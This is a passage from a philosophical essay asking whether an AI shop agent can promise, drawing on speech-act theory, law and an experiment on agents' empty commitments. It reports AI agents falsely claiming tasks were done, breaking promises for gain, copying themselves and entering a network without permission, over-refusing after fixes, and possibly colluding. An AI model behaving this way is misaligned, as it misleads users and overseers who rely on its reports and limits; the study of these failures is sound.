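The whole agent, including its access to the shop's records and its task list, is the candidate that best fits the week's events. If both chats share one task list, that list has a single entry for the refund decision, so duplicating the chat doesn't create a second promiser. The switch replaces one part of the agent, and the rest continues. This candidate fails if someone also copies the scaffold, or replaces its parts one by one until nothing from Monday is left.

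Perrier and Bennett think language-model agents struggle to meet four conditions. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings (identifiability). The agent must remain the same agent during a run, even as it changes (continuity), and from one run to another, despite small disturbances (persistence). Its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another (consistency). Robin could easily fail the consistency condition in the two chats. If the customer words her complaint slightly differently in each, Robin might approve the refund in one and reject it in the other.

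People contradict themselves too, so consistency has to be a matter of degree. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. The shop could rerun Friday's conversation many times with slightly different wording and count how often Robin acknowledges the promise. A high rate would support treating the agent as one thing for this purpose, even if no one could say exactly where its boundaries are.

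The company is the most durable candidate. It will still exist on Friday whatever happens to the chats, and the customer knows where to write to it. But if the company made the promise, the word "I" was misleading because it meant "we". As with a refusal on the shop's behalf, this leaves open whether Robin itself promised anything.

### Counting agents for the law

Lawyers face a version of this problem whenever an AI agent causes harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up a slow internet connection. One of these programs connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the programs no longer exist.

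Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. Thin identification connects each action of an AI system to a human being, such as its owner or user, so that the law can hold that person responsible. Thick identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could discourage an agent directly by making harmful conduct an obstacle to its goals. They think the law needs both, because even careful owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

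A penalty works only if it reaches the agent whose goals produced the harm. One example involves identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame when Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both are content whenever either succeeds, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. The right way to count agents therefore depends on how the twins' goals are related, not on how many bodies they have.

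For the same reason, Arbel and colleagues look for psychological rather than physical continuity. Parfit and other philosophers have asked whether a traveller would survive a machine that destroyed her body and rebuilt it elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues set aside the physical side of that question for AI agents, since one conversation may already move between data centres on several continents. They look for beliefs and desires that work together to produce action, and the system only has to behave as if it had them. They admit that such combinations of beliefs and desires are hard to find when agents swarm, copy themselves or change piece by piece.

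Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create the units. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal entity that publicly identified people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's secure digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could grant limited permissions to others. Ownership would solve the thin problem. For the thick one, they rely on incentives in a market that doesn't exist yet. They predict that, because AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, the managers would have reason to share control only with systems that shared their goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of resources.

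If Robin were an A-corp, it would be easy to tell who promised the refund, because a promise made under its certificate would remain the A-corp's even after the chat was copied and the model replaced. But goals alone would be a poor guide to who promised. Two sisters may both want their mother's roof repaired, though only one has promised to pay the roofer. Punishing both might get the roofer paid sooner, but only one of them would have broken a promise.

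### When no fact settles it

Having several overlapping candidates for what made the promise is different from having none. On Monday the weights, the instance, the thread and the scaffold all helped produce one sentence, and in most conversations all four are involved throughout. One could argue that uncertainty about which one made the promise rules out ownership, because if no fact settles the matter, nothing can truthfully say "that was mine". But we can know that someone has climbed a mountain without knowing exactly where the mountain ends, and an action may likewise have an owner whose boundaries are unclear.

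When the candidates do differ, people can adopt a rule for which one counts. Perrier and Bennett themselves say that companies, which have no bodies, get their identity from stable institutional practices such as law. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that what matters is whether an entity is "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. Under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach, without supposing that the ship is conscious. The shop could likewise rule that each new version of Robin takes over all open promises, and that copying a chat never increases what is owed.

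Such a rule can determine who owes the customer a decision on Friday, but it can't explain why Robin made the promise on Monday. A manager who takes over a department can honour her predecessor's promises and apologise for the department when it breaks one. She can't say from memory what he was thinking, and his carelessness reveals nothing about her character. An updated Robin would be in much the same position. A rule like this can therefore be enough for accountability, which concerns who must make amends, but attributability and answerability need some real connection to whatever produced the act.

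The comparison with firms is also limited because, when a firm breaks a promise, the law usually attributes to the firm a decision that particular people made for their own reasons. A convention for AI agents would need something inside the agent that makes decisions for its own reasons, as those people do. Deciding how to count agents doesn't show that they contain any such thing.

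## Can an AI system make a promise?

Suppose the shop has settled how to count agents, and everyone treats Robin as one agent from Monday to Friday. We still don't know whether Robin promised anything by writing, "I promise to send you a decision on your refund by Friday." That depends on what a promise requires, and Searle gave the classic list of requirements.

### Searle's conditions

In *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, Ogleznev sets out Searle's conditions for a promise. The speaker must be talking about a future act of her own. The hearer must want her to do it, and she must believe that he does. It must not be obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway, as it would be if she promised to keep breathing. She must intend to do it, and she must intend her words to oblige her to do it, since Searle took the point of a promise to be taking on an obligation. In *Empty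 Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite Searle and add that a promise presupposes that the speaker can perform the act.

Robin's sentence is about something Robin will do, and the customer wants the decision. The scaffold can make Robin able to deliver it, with a scheduler that restarts Robin on Friday, access to the order, permission to approve refunds and a way to send the message. A stored note of the promise would provide much of what a commitment requires if it guided Robin on Friday, although Searle would still deny that Robin intends anything.

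The obligation is harder to supply. Adding a scheduler lets Robin send the customer a decision, but doesn't oblige it to. Searle also required the speaker to intend her words to create the obligation and to produce a certain belief in the hearer, so a promiser needs thoughts about someone else's mind.

### Can a language model mean anything by its words?

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't perform speech acts, such as promising, because they lack a theory of mind. A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. Tiehen's argument that models lack one begins with causation.

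Church records from Murcia in Spain show that between 1600 and 1836 the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. In symbols, P(rain | prayer) > P(rain). The researchers who studied the records think droughts explain the pattern, because droughts led people to pray and tended to be followed by rain. If so, P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability of rain when someone makes people pray, would be no higher than usual. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that we can't tell from statistics alone which explanation is right, so a system can learn about causes only if it starts with some causal assumptions. On this view, standard language models start with none.

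Tiehen then argues that understanding minds requires understanding causes, such as that fear makes people flee and that beliefs and desires together produce action. A system with no grasp of causes would therefore have no concept of belief. In the tradition of the philosophers Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it partly because the hearer recognises that intention. Many philosophers in that tradition extend this requirement to all speech acts. Tiehen claims only that models can't have this intention, because they lack the concept of belief, and leaves open whether they have intentions of other kinds. On his view, Robin's sentence has its ordinary English meaning, but Robin doesn't mean anything by it.

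He acknowledges that his premises are disputed. Some philosophers think that an assertion expresses the speaker's own belief and need not aim to affect anyone else's, which might let models assert things even if he is right about causation. The causal premise can also be challenged. Pearl's point concerns data that record only correlations, but much of what models read reports interventions, such as what happened when doctors gave a drug to half of their patients. Developers also train agents by letting them act and scoring the results. An agent that edits a program and sees a test pass has learned what followed from its own intervention.

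Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. On questions with six layers of thoughts about thoughts, GPT-4 answered 93% correctly and human adults 82%. Tiehen replies that words like "belief" are visible in text, so a model can learn how people use them without inferring a hidden mental state. He adds that a system that really understood minds would use that understanding constantly, and that regular lying or blackmail to reach its goals would be much better evidence than test scores. In some recent experiments, models broke promises for gain, which comes close to the evidence he describes, although the experimenters designed the situations. Tiehen could also attribute that behaviour to patterns in text, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against his view.

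### Promising on someone else's behalf

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) use the case of a Missouri tax clerk to show that someone who speaks for an institution doesn't need the elaborate intention Grice described. The clerk writes to a woman that she still owes $198 and will face a charge if she doesn't pay. He has warned her on the state's behalf, provided that the state authorised him to write and the letter stays within what the state is committed to.

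They also replace intentions with objectives, which they think a system could have without being conscious. Roughly, a system has an objective when it represents some change to make in the world, has the concepts involved, and can draw inferences from that representation. They imagine a program that sends fines to drivers caught by speed cameras. It conveys information but has no objectives, so they doubt that it asserts anything. Their imaginary RobotCop stops drivers, asks why they were speeding, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros, and they conclude that it would perform speech acts on behalf of the police. They claim only that such a machine is technologically possible, but Robin, which reads complaints and decides how to answer them, resembles RobotCop more than it resembles the camera program.

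On this account, Robin's promise is the shop's, which leaves open whether Robin could promise anything on its own behalf. The account also covers only what the shop has authorised. If Robin promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids, it is unclear on this account whether anyone has promised it. Whether the law would still bind the company is a separate question.

#### Promises from unknown authors

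Someone who receives a promise by email may not know whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens presents this as a dilemma. If a promise requires a human speaker's intention, people can no longer be confident that an emailed promise is a promise. If models' emails can also count as promises, that intention can't be necessary, and humans may sometimes perform speech acts without intending to.

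Cousens accepts the second option. He proposes that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the "conversational score", a running record of what has been said and what the parties may now take for granted. People could then keep treating emailed promises as promises without first finding out who wrote them.

But a candidate who receives a job offer from a manager's account relies on the manager having authorised it, whoever chose the words. Secretaries drafted such letters before language models existed, and the offers were still the managers'. People can therefore rely on an emailed promise without knowing who wrote it, as long as it is clear whose promise it is. When that isn't clear, the score is little help, because both parties may accept that a refund decision is due by Friday and still disagree about who owes it.

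#### When nobody stands behind the promise

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that sometimes no person or company owes what a chatbot promised. He accepts that present shopping assistants are proxies, so if someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that keeps learning in its owner's home and comes with a manual telling the owner to expect mistakes for the first year or so. Alexa 2.0 promises to buy its owner a new product as soon as the product goes on sale, then fails to buy it. Amazon can check that the program works as designed, but it can't explain this failure and had no control over it.

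Löhr concludes that Amazon hasn't broken a promise to the customer, since it sold her a working product that was still learning. But a promise creates an obligation to a particular person, and here no one seems to have that obligation. Either chatbots don't really speak, in which case he thinks we have no words for what they do, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include them. Löhr prefers the second option.

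One reply is that a person can owe something without having controlled what created the obligation. A restaurant owner whose trainee waiter promises a customer a table on Saturday may owe her the table, even though he couldn't have predicted what the trainee would say. If Amazon lets Alexa make promises on its behalf, it can owe the purchase in the same way. If Amazon has made clear that it doesn't stand behind Alexa's promises, the device's owner has been told to treat "I promise" as an unreliable forecast. She may be disappointed, but nobody has broken a promise to her. Similarly, people say that a satnav told them to turn left without thinking that it owes them anything if the road is closed.

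Löhr can still point out that complaining to Amazon won't teach Alexa to do better, while correcting Alexa might. That is a good reason to address criticism to the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine owes anything. A talk abstract, *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein*, suggests a way around the dilemma. On its view, a model's output counts as speech in some of our practices and not in others, and neither way of talking is more correct. A difficulty arises when the customer reads Robin's sentence as a promise and the shop regards it as generated text.

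### A promise as a relation between two parties

Computer scientists have a way of describing commitments that requires no view about minds. Tang and colleagues take it from Munindar Singh and from Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, and write a commitment as

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩.

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. In Robin's case, x is Robin, y is the customer, and α is sending her a decision. The condition φ, that she has asked for a refund, is already met, and δ ends on Friday. She could supply ρ by writing "never mind the refund". A program can store all of this, check on Friday whether the decision was sent, and cancel the entry if she releases Robin.

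The formula sets out the terms of a commitment, but naming x as the debtor doesn't make x able to owe anything. Something else, such as a social practice or the law, has to do that. The formula is useful because it makes one of the conditions for promising exact. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing the agent can do, with the tools and software it has, would carry out α within δ when φ holds.

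An AI agent's promise can be empty in three ways. The agent may lack the means, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" but has no email tool. It may not be running at the right time, as when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow" and nothing will start it tomorrow. Or someone else may have to act, as when it says "A colleague will call you back" but can't pass the request on. Tang and colleagues call these capability, temporal and agentive failures.

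### The Empty Commitments experiment

Tang and colleagues gathered 293 requests for something to happen later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." About half came from templates, and the rest came from collections of voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages. They sent each request to agents in five setups. The first had no tools. The second had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three had these basic tools and one addition each: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff.

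The study covered four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. Each model played either a general assistant or a support agent for a utility company, with or without a short statement of what it could do after the conversation. This produced 23,440 replies. A separate program looked for promises in each reply without knowing which tools the model had. Fixed rules determined whether the model could keep some of these promises, and another language model judged the rest.

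For promises the agent could keep, they checked whether it had called a suitable tool before handing the conversation back to the user. An agent that writes "I'll remind you at 9 am" without calling the scheduler fails this test. They checked only that the agent made the call, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass. They also counted false claims that something was already done, such as "Reminder set" when no tool had set one.

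The general assistant failed in 45.9% of its replies when it had no tools and no description of its situation. It made an empty promise in 37.2% and a false claim in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, it said it couldn't do what the user asked or explained how the user could arrange it. Requests to remember something for next time produced the most failures, at 82% across both roles.

Adding a scheduler reduced failures to 14.8%. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details such as the time, 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call still lacked one. The support agent failed less often than the general assistant, but when no tools were available, 27.3% of its promises were about what a colleague or team would do, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's.

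The frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies in the bare setup. It usually declined openly, and made no false claim in any of its 5,860 replies. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and it failed to make the necessary call for an estimated 1.2% of its promises. The 95% interval for that estimate is 0 to 4%, so it only weakly supports the researchers' claim that the problem persists in every model they tested. The same model judged all the replies, including its own.

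The exact rates for the smaller models are uncertain too. Two people labelled a sample of 300 replies. The automatic checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it marked. Even if every such disagreement were a false alarm, the failure rate in the bare setup would be at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on every request asking for later action. The researchers estimate that chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contain about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies, largely because users rarely asked for anything to happen later.

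#### What the fixes cost

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model the facts about when it runs and what it can do, instructing it never to promise anything it hadn't arranged with a tool, and having the checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. A remedy can backfire by making the model turn down requests it could have fulfilled. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the four smaller models.

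| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting did best in the setup with a scheduler, but it increased needless refusals by 5 points in the setup with memory. Its results are probably somewhat inflated, because the checker that flagged the replies also scored them afterwards. Rewriting also left the agent's tool calls unchanged. It could replace "I'll remind you at 9 am" with an honest statement that no reminder was set, but the user still got no reminder.

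### Empty, broken and insincere promises

An empty promise was impossible to keep from the start, whereas a broken promise is one the speaker could have kept but didn't. An insincere promise, like that of Austin's cheat, stays insincere even if the speaker later changes her mind and keeps it. A promise can be both empty and sincere, as when a man promises to lend his sister his car tomorrow without knowing that thieves took it an hour ago. Mendoza makes the general point in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that sincerity doesn't guarantee that the speaker can do what he promised.

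Many of the models' empty promises may be like the man's. Telling the smaller models that they couldn't act after the conversation cut their failure rate from 45.9% to 25%, which suggests that ignorance caused nearly half of the failures. The rest are harder to excuse, because a person who promised a reminder just after being told she couldn't send one would be either careless or insincere.

Suppose an agent promises to send a reminder in the morning and has a scheduler but doesn't use it. The promise isn't empty, because the agent could have kept it. But if nothing will start the agent again in time, the promise is effectively broken once the agent's turn ends, even though the reminder isn't due until morning.

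An agent's tools and settings show whether its promise is empty, and its later log shows whether it broke the promise. Neither shows whether the promise was insincere, because that depends on what the agent intended. Searle counted an insincere promise as a promise, while Ogleznev argues that a promise requires the intention to perform it. If Ogleznev is right, anyone who denies that Robin has intentions must also deny that it can promise, even insincerely.

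Tang and colleagues also describe several 2026 studies of agents that could have done what they said. In Kwan Soo Shin's *The Compliance Gap*, agents accepted an instruction about how to do a task and broke it within the same turn. Nolan Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported unfinished work as done, and Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich found reports that didn't match the agents' logs. Jerick Shi and colleagues found that models in strategic situations broke public promises when doing so benefited them.

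These are different kinds of failure. An agent that reports unfinished work as done makes a false statement about the past, which may hide a broken promise but isn't one itself. An agent that drops an instruction halfway through a task may have lost track of it. Breaking a promise for gain is closest to what people usually mean by going back on one's word, but the agent might never have meant to keep the promise.

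An experimenter could test an agent's promise by revealing the reward for breaking it only after the agent had promised. If the agent then took the reward, it had not been planning to when it made the promise. The experimenter should also offer the same reward to agents that had promised nothing. If they took it just as often, promising made no difference to what the agents did, and the promises were not commitments.

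If agents that had promised held back from taking the reward more often, it might still be because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier text. To test this, the other party should release the agent in some runs by saying it no longer needs to keep its promise. A person released this way is free to take the reward. An agent that held back before its release and took the reward afterwards would be treating the promise as something it owed to that party.

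## Must a commitment be impossible to undo?

On Thursday, the shop could reset Robin to a copy of its conversation and notes saved early on Monday, before Robin promised the customer a decision. Some writers think an AI system can't commit itself to anything if someone can reset it like this.

Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not as a stand-in for its owner. He required little of a system for it to count as having beliefs, but much more for it to make a promise. He thought that robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". Prison would barely inconvenience a robot, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone kept its software and memories. He compared this to people having weekly backups. Someone backed up on Friday night could dive off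 a high bridge without a bungee cord on Saturday and be restored on Sunday.

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he never wanted to frame an AI's picture, because he could get a thousand equally good ones by refreshing the browser. He says the system never really "commits" to anything, since anyone can rewind it and run it again. He admits that this complaint is unfair to AI systems, because it depends on people looking at the alternatives.

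There is a strong argument that a system can't commit itself to anything if its operator can reset it. Committing oneself means giving something up. A woman who accepts one job and turns down another can't count on getting the second one back, which is partly why her new employer can rely on her. A system that can be reset gives up nothing, because every option it rejected is still available in the saved copy. It also has nothing to lose by going back on its word.

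But the shop can restore Monday's copy, while Robin can't recover the options it rejected unless the scaffold gives it a tool to do so. The argument also leaves out the customer. Suppose she turned down a friend's second-hand coat because she expected a refund soon and planned to buy a new one. Resetting Robin won't bring back the friend's offer. Aaronson's pictures were different because nobody had relied on them.

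Rerunning a system matters more when someone chooses among the results. If an employee regenerated Robin's reply ten times and sent the tenth, the promise would look more like the employee's. Aaronson similarly suggests that in art, the person who picks one version has made the "executive decision". The fact that a system could have produced other replies doesn't have this effect.

In *Identity from the Outside*, a preprint about AI copies of people's personalities, Brunet (2026) gives up an earlier claim that a resettable copy must eventually behave differently from a person, because a saved copy that nobody uses and the agent doesn't know about has no effect on the agent's behavior. Brunet now conjectures only that resettability tends to weaken signs of caution and commitment under certain conditions. The agent must have information about whether others can restore it, and act on that information.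 Events must have lasting consequences for its own goals or resources. Observers must probe it over a long period, and the signs must be hard to fake. Brunet proposes an experiment that separates what the agent believes about resets from what its operator can actually do. If agents broke more promises when they believed a reset was coming, whether or not it was, the belief would be the cause.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

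The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by binding themselves. Suppose a village has one café, and a rival is thinking of opening another. The owner threatens a price war if he does. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Rival | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 5 |
| The rival opens and the owner shares the trade | 2 | 2 |
| The rival opens and the owner starts a price war | −1 | 0 |

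Once the rival has opened, the owner gets 2 by sharing the trade and 0 by fighting, so she will share. The rival can work this out, so he ignores her threat and opens, because he gets 2 by opening and 0 by staying away. But if she first signs a contract that forces her to undercut any competitor, and she can't get out of it, he expects −1 from opening and stays away. She then gets 5 instead of 2 because she removed the option to share, which she would otherwise have chosen.

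The contract is risky because a rival who hasn't heard of it may open anyway and leave her with 0. If p is the probability that he stays out, she expects 5p with the contract and 2 without it, so signing is better only if p is above 0.4.

She could also deter him with a contract she could break. If breaking it cost her 3, sharing the trade would bring her 2 − 3 = −1, so she would still prefer to fight. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. So even in Schelling's kind of case, a commitment can work when backing down is possible, as long as the penalty is large enough. If the owner let an AI agent set her prices but could restore an earlier copy of it without penalty, the agent's threat would be as weak as her own.

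The example is about what the rival has reason to believe. A stubborn owner who has decided to fight, and will, is committed even if he thinks she is bluffing. He opens, she fights, and both do badly. Dennett's word "credible" raises a similar issue. A dying woman who promises her nurse to keep a secret faces no penalty for telling it, but she can still promise, and the nurse may trust her because she knows her. Dennett could reply that the woman learned to keep her word during a life in which breaking it had costs. That may explain how people become trustworthy, but it doesn't show that each promise needs a penalty behind it. (Whether people could make a penalty matter to an AI system is a separate question.)

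### Programs that read each other

A program can also be credible without having anything to lose. The standard illustration uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version with caps. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each prefers the other's colour. Each can either keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose that having both caps is worth 3, only the preferred cap 2, only the other cap 1, and no cap 0. If Rose gives Bill her cap, he gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it to her. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it away. Bill therefore keeps his cap, and Rose keeps hers for the same reason, so each gets 1, although they would each have got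 2 by swapping.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose Bill and Rose both submit this program: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, hand over the cap. Otherwise, keep it." The texts match, so both programs hand over their caps, and each player gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program detects the difference and keeps his cap, which leaves her with at most 1. Bill is in the same position, so neither can gain by changing programs. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. He proved that the same method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could get if the others tried to keep that player's payoff as low as possible.

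These programs have no memory and aren't deterred by penalties, and anyone could copy them or run them again. Bill can still trust Rose's program because his own can read it. But Rose must run the same program that his read. If she could replace it after that, she could end up with both caps. The programs' text therefore has to stay fixed only until they act.

Matching texts is a fragile method, since one extra blank line would end the cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical proof instead, so that programs with different code could cooperate without ever cooperating with one that defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe one such program, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates only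 if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though the requirement looks circular, because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), the outcomes of even single games between such programs "remain counterintuitive and poorly understood".

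#### What language models lack

Tennenholtz assumed that the programs run on a shared computer, use an agreed language, always stop with a definite choice, and can read each other in full. A language-model agent can meet the requirement to stop, because its scaffold can impose a time limit and treat silence as a "no". Reading an agent in full is much harder. Duclaux and colleagues point out that others may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights. Even when a developer publishes the weights, nobody can tell from those billions of numbers how the agent will treat a particular customer. Checking that two agents have the same weights isn't enough, because their instructions, notes and conversations also affect what they do. An operator can also change the instructions or switch the model after the other side has looked, as the shop did with Robin on Wednesday.

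Partial information may still help. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a probability estimate of which program they face. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation. (They regard this as a danger as well, since AI agents that are supposed to check one another might collude.)

Agents could also publish their policies in ordinary English. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) notes that in a 2013 tournament of programs that received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. In Glass's own game, one player decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all, and each player's strategy is a short document that everyone can read. A language model reads both documents to work out what the first player's strategy implies. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters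 did best. The model can handle paraphrases, which would defeat a program that compares texts, but it sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy. In one set-up, receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one, so players had a lot to lose if they were misread.

Glass's players can't announce one policy and follow another, because the language model applies whatever they wrote. A real agent may depart from its published instructions, but it could avoid this problem by handing its decision to a simple program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that read and responded to each other's code. Robin could similarly schedule a few lines of code that approve the refund at 5 p.m. on Friday if nobody has decided by then. The customer could check those lines without knowing anything about Robin's weights, but she would also need to know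 that the shop couldn't quietly delete the code.

### Keeping a promise one cannot break

People can keep a promise they couldn't have broken, though some say otherwise. Suppose a man promises to sit with his sick brother until the nurse arrives, and the door jams behind him. If he spends the night trying to force it open, he stays but doesn't keep his word. If he stays because he promised, and never tries the door, he keeps his word without knowing that he had no choice. (John Locke used a similar case, of a man who gladly stays in a locked room, to discuss freedom.) So he fails to keep his promise only if he stays because he can't leave. Robin's program, even if nothing could stop it on Friday, is more like a standing order at a bank. A woman who sets one up to repay a loan keeps her promise by setting it up.

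Three things can be irreversible: the effects of an action on the world, a change in the agent, and the agent's decision, if the agent cannot revise it.

#### Effects on the world

An agent can have irreversible effects even if its operator can reset it completely. *Revisable by Design* (2026) says that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later text, but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world. Reading a file changes nothing, and some actions can be exactly reversed, but others can't. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any form of rollback, and no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible outside effect. If Robin pays the refund by a transfer that the bank won't reverse, restoring Monday's Robin leaves the money in the customer's account.

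Commitment doesn't require such effects, though. The travel agent had settled on the 9 a.m. flight before it booked anything. Such effects also don't create a commitment, since an agent can permanently delete a customer's record by accident.

#### Changes in the agent

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) gives mortality a role in how agents come to care. Mortality here means that an agent can enter states in which it can't continue and no outside reset will rescue it. One could extend this to promises and argue that an agent that nothing can damage has no reason to care what happens. But an agent that cares about its own survival may still not care whether a customer gets a promised refund, and people keep many promises that have nothing to do with their survival.

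A reset also doesn't have to erase a decision. In simulations reported in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), researchers killed and reset agents mid-task, and the agents' past came from a shared record, not from anything left in their private processes. *Quine* (2026) calls for the reverse, "rollback without amnesia", which would undo an agent's changes to files while preserving what it had learned. An agent reset that way could remember its promise but lose all the work it had done to keep it.

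The shop's reset is more drastic, because it takes Robin back to before the promise. The blog post *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) imagines a conscious AI person, Shriya, who promises in July to give lectures in China and then dies in a parachuting accident. A new Shriya, restored from a backup made in March, has no memory of the promise and dreads the trip. The post suggests that perhaps she should go, but maybe not if the backup were five years old. She may have inherited an obligation, but she hasn't decided to go. The original Shriya did decide in July, and her decision was no less real because a backup existed, just as a couple can be committed to their marriage in a country that allows divorce.

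#### Being unable to revise

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that genuine agency requires the ability to treat certain boundaries as non-negotiable, and that language models trained on human ratings can't be governed by norms. The requirement is partly right, since if Robin would drop its promise for a slightly better outcome, it was never committed. But a person can refuse to trade a promise for money and still break it to take an injured child to hospital. Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, counts revising commitments among the things that make a thinker answerable, along with forming them, keeping them over time and noticing when they conflict.

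*Where Reliability Lives* also contains a clear case of failing to revise. In each of three runs, an agent wrongly came to believe that some delivered ore was still lying loose. Over a simulated week, it tried more than 800 times to haul the ore to where it already was, and the environment rejected every attempt. Such an agent is extremely persistent, but it would be a poor choice for keeping a promise because it doesn't correct its mistakes.

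A commitment therefore doesn't have to be irreversible in any of these ways. The agent only has to make a decision and not reconsider it without a reason, which it can do even if someone else could erase the decision. But the shop might use resets to escape promises it no longer wants to keep. A man who took a pill to forget his debts would still owe the money, but his friends would have good reason not to lend him more. The customer's best protection is her own copy of Monday's chat, which the shop can't reset.

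## Does it take recognition by others?

The customer's copy of Monday's chat proves that Robin wrote "I promise", but people may still not treat that sentence as a promise. Some philosophers think an utterance is a promise or a refusal partly because others treat it as one. On their view, whether Robin made a promise depends partly on how the people Robin was writing to took the sentence.

### A "no" that the hearer misses

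The philosophers Jennifer Hornsby and Rae Langton developed an influential version of this view in a debate about free speech and pornography. Hornsby's *Free Speech and Hate Speech* (2003) gives the example of a woman who warns a man about a bull. Her warning succeeds if he takes her to be warning him, even if he doesn't believe her. Hornsby uses "reciprocity" for people's readiness to take one another's words as the speaker means them.

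Sometimes that readiness fails. Hornsby and Langton (1998), in *Free Speech and Illocution*, borrow a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which an actor's part requires him to shout "Fire!" If a real fire breaks out and he shouts again, the audience will think he is still acting, so he warns nobody, even though he says the right words and means them.

Hornsby and Langton argue that the same can happen to a woman who says "no" to sex. If pornography has led a man to think that women who say "no" are only being coy, he may not realise that she is trying to refuse. On their account she then hasn't refused, because refusing requires uptake, the hearer's recognition of what she is trying to do. They hold that free speech protects what people do with words as well as the words themselves, so they count this silencing as a loss of free speech.

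### Does the hearer decide?

Daniel Jacobson objected that this has an absurd consequence, namely that if the woman didn't refuse, then she consented and the man didn't rape her. Hornsby and Langton reply that a woman must intend to consent, so a man's taking her to consent is never enough. McDonald (2020), in *Your word against mine*, agrees that a lack of refusal is not consent. She adds that the man also wrongs the woman by failing to recognise a refusal he should have recognised.

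Alexander Bird denied that refusing requires uptake, the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing. *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011) tries to answer his objection. William Alston made a similar point about requests. Someone who calls for a towel and goes unheard can still say, "I asked you for a towel, but you didn't hear me." McDonald answers that the speaker is probably reporting only the words she uttered. That answer is harder to accept for refusals, because a woman whose partner misunderstood her has good reason to insist that she did refuse.

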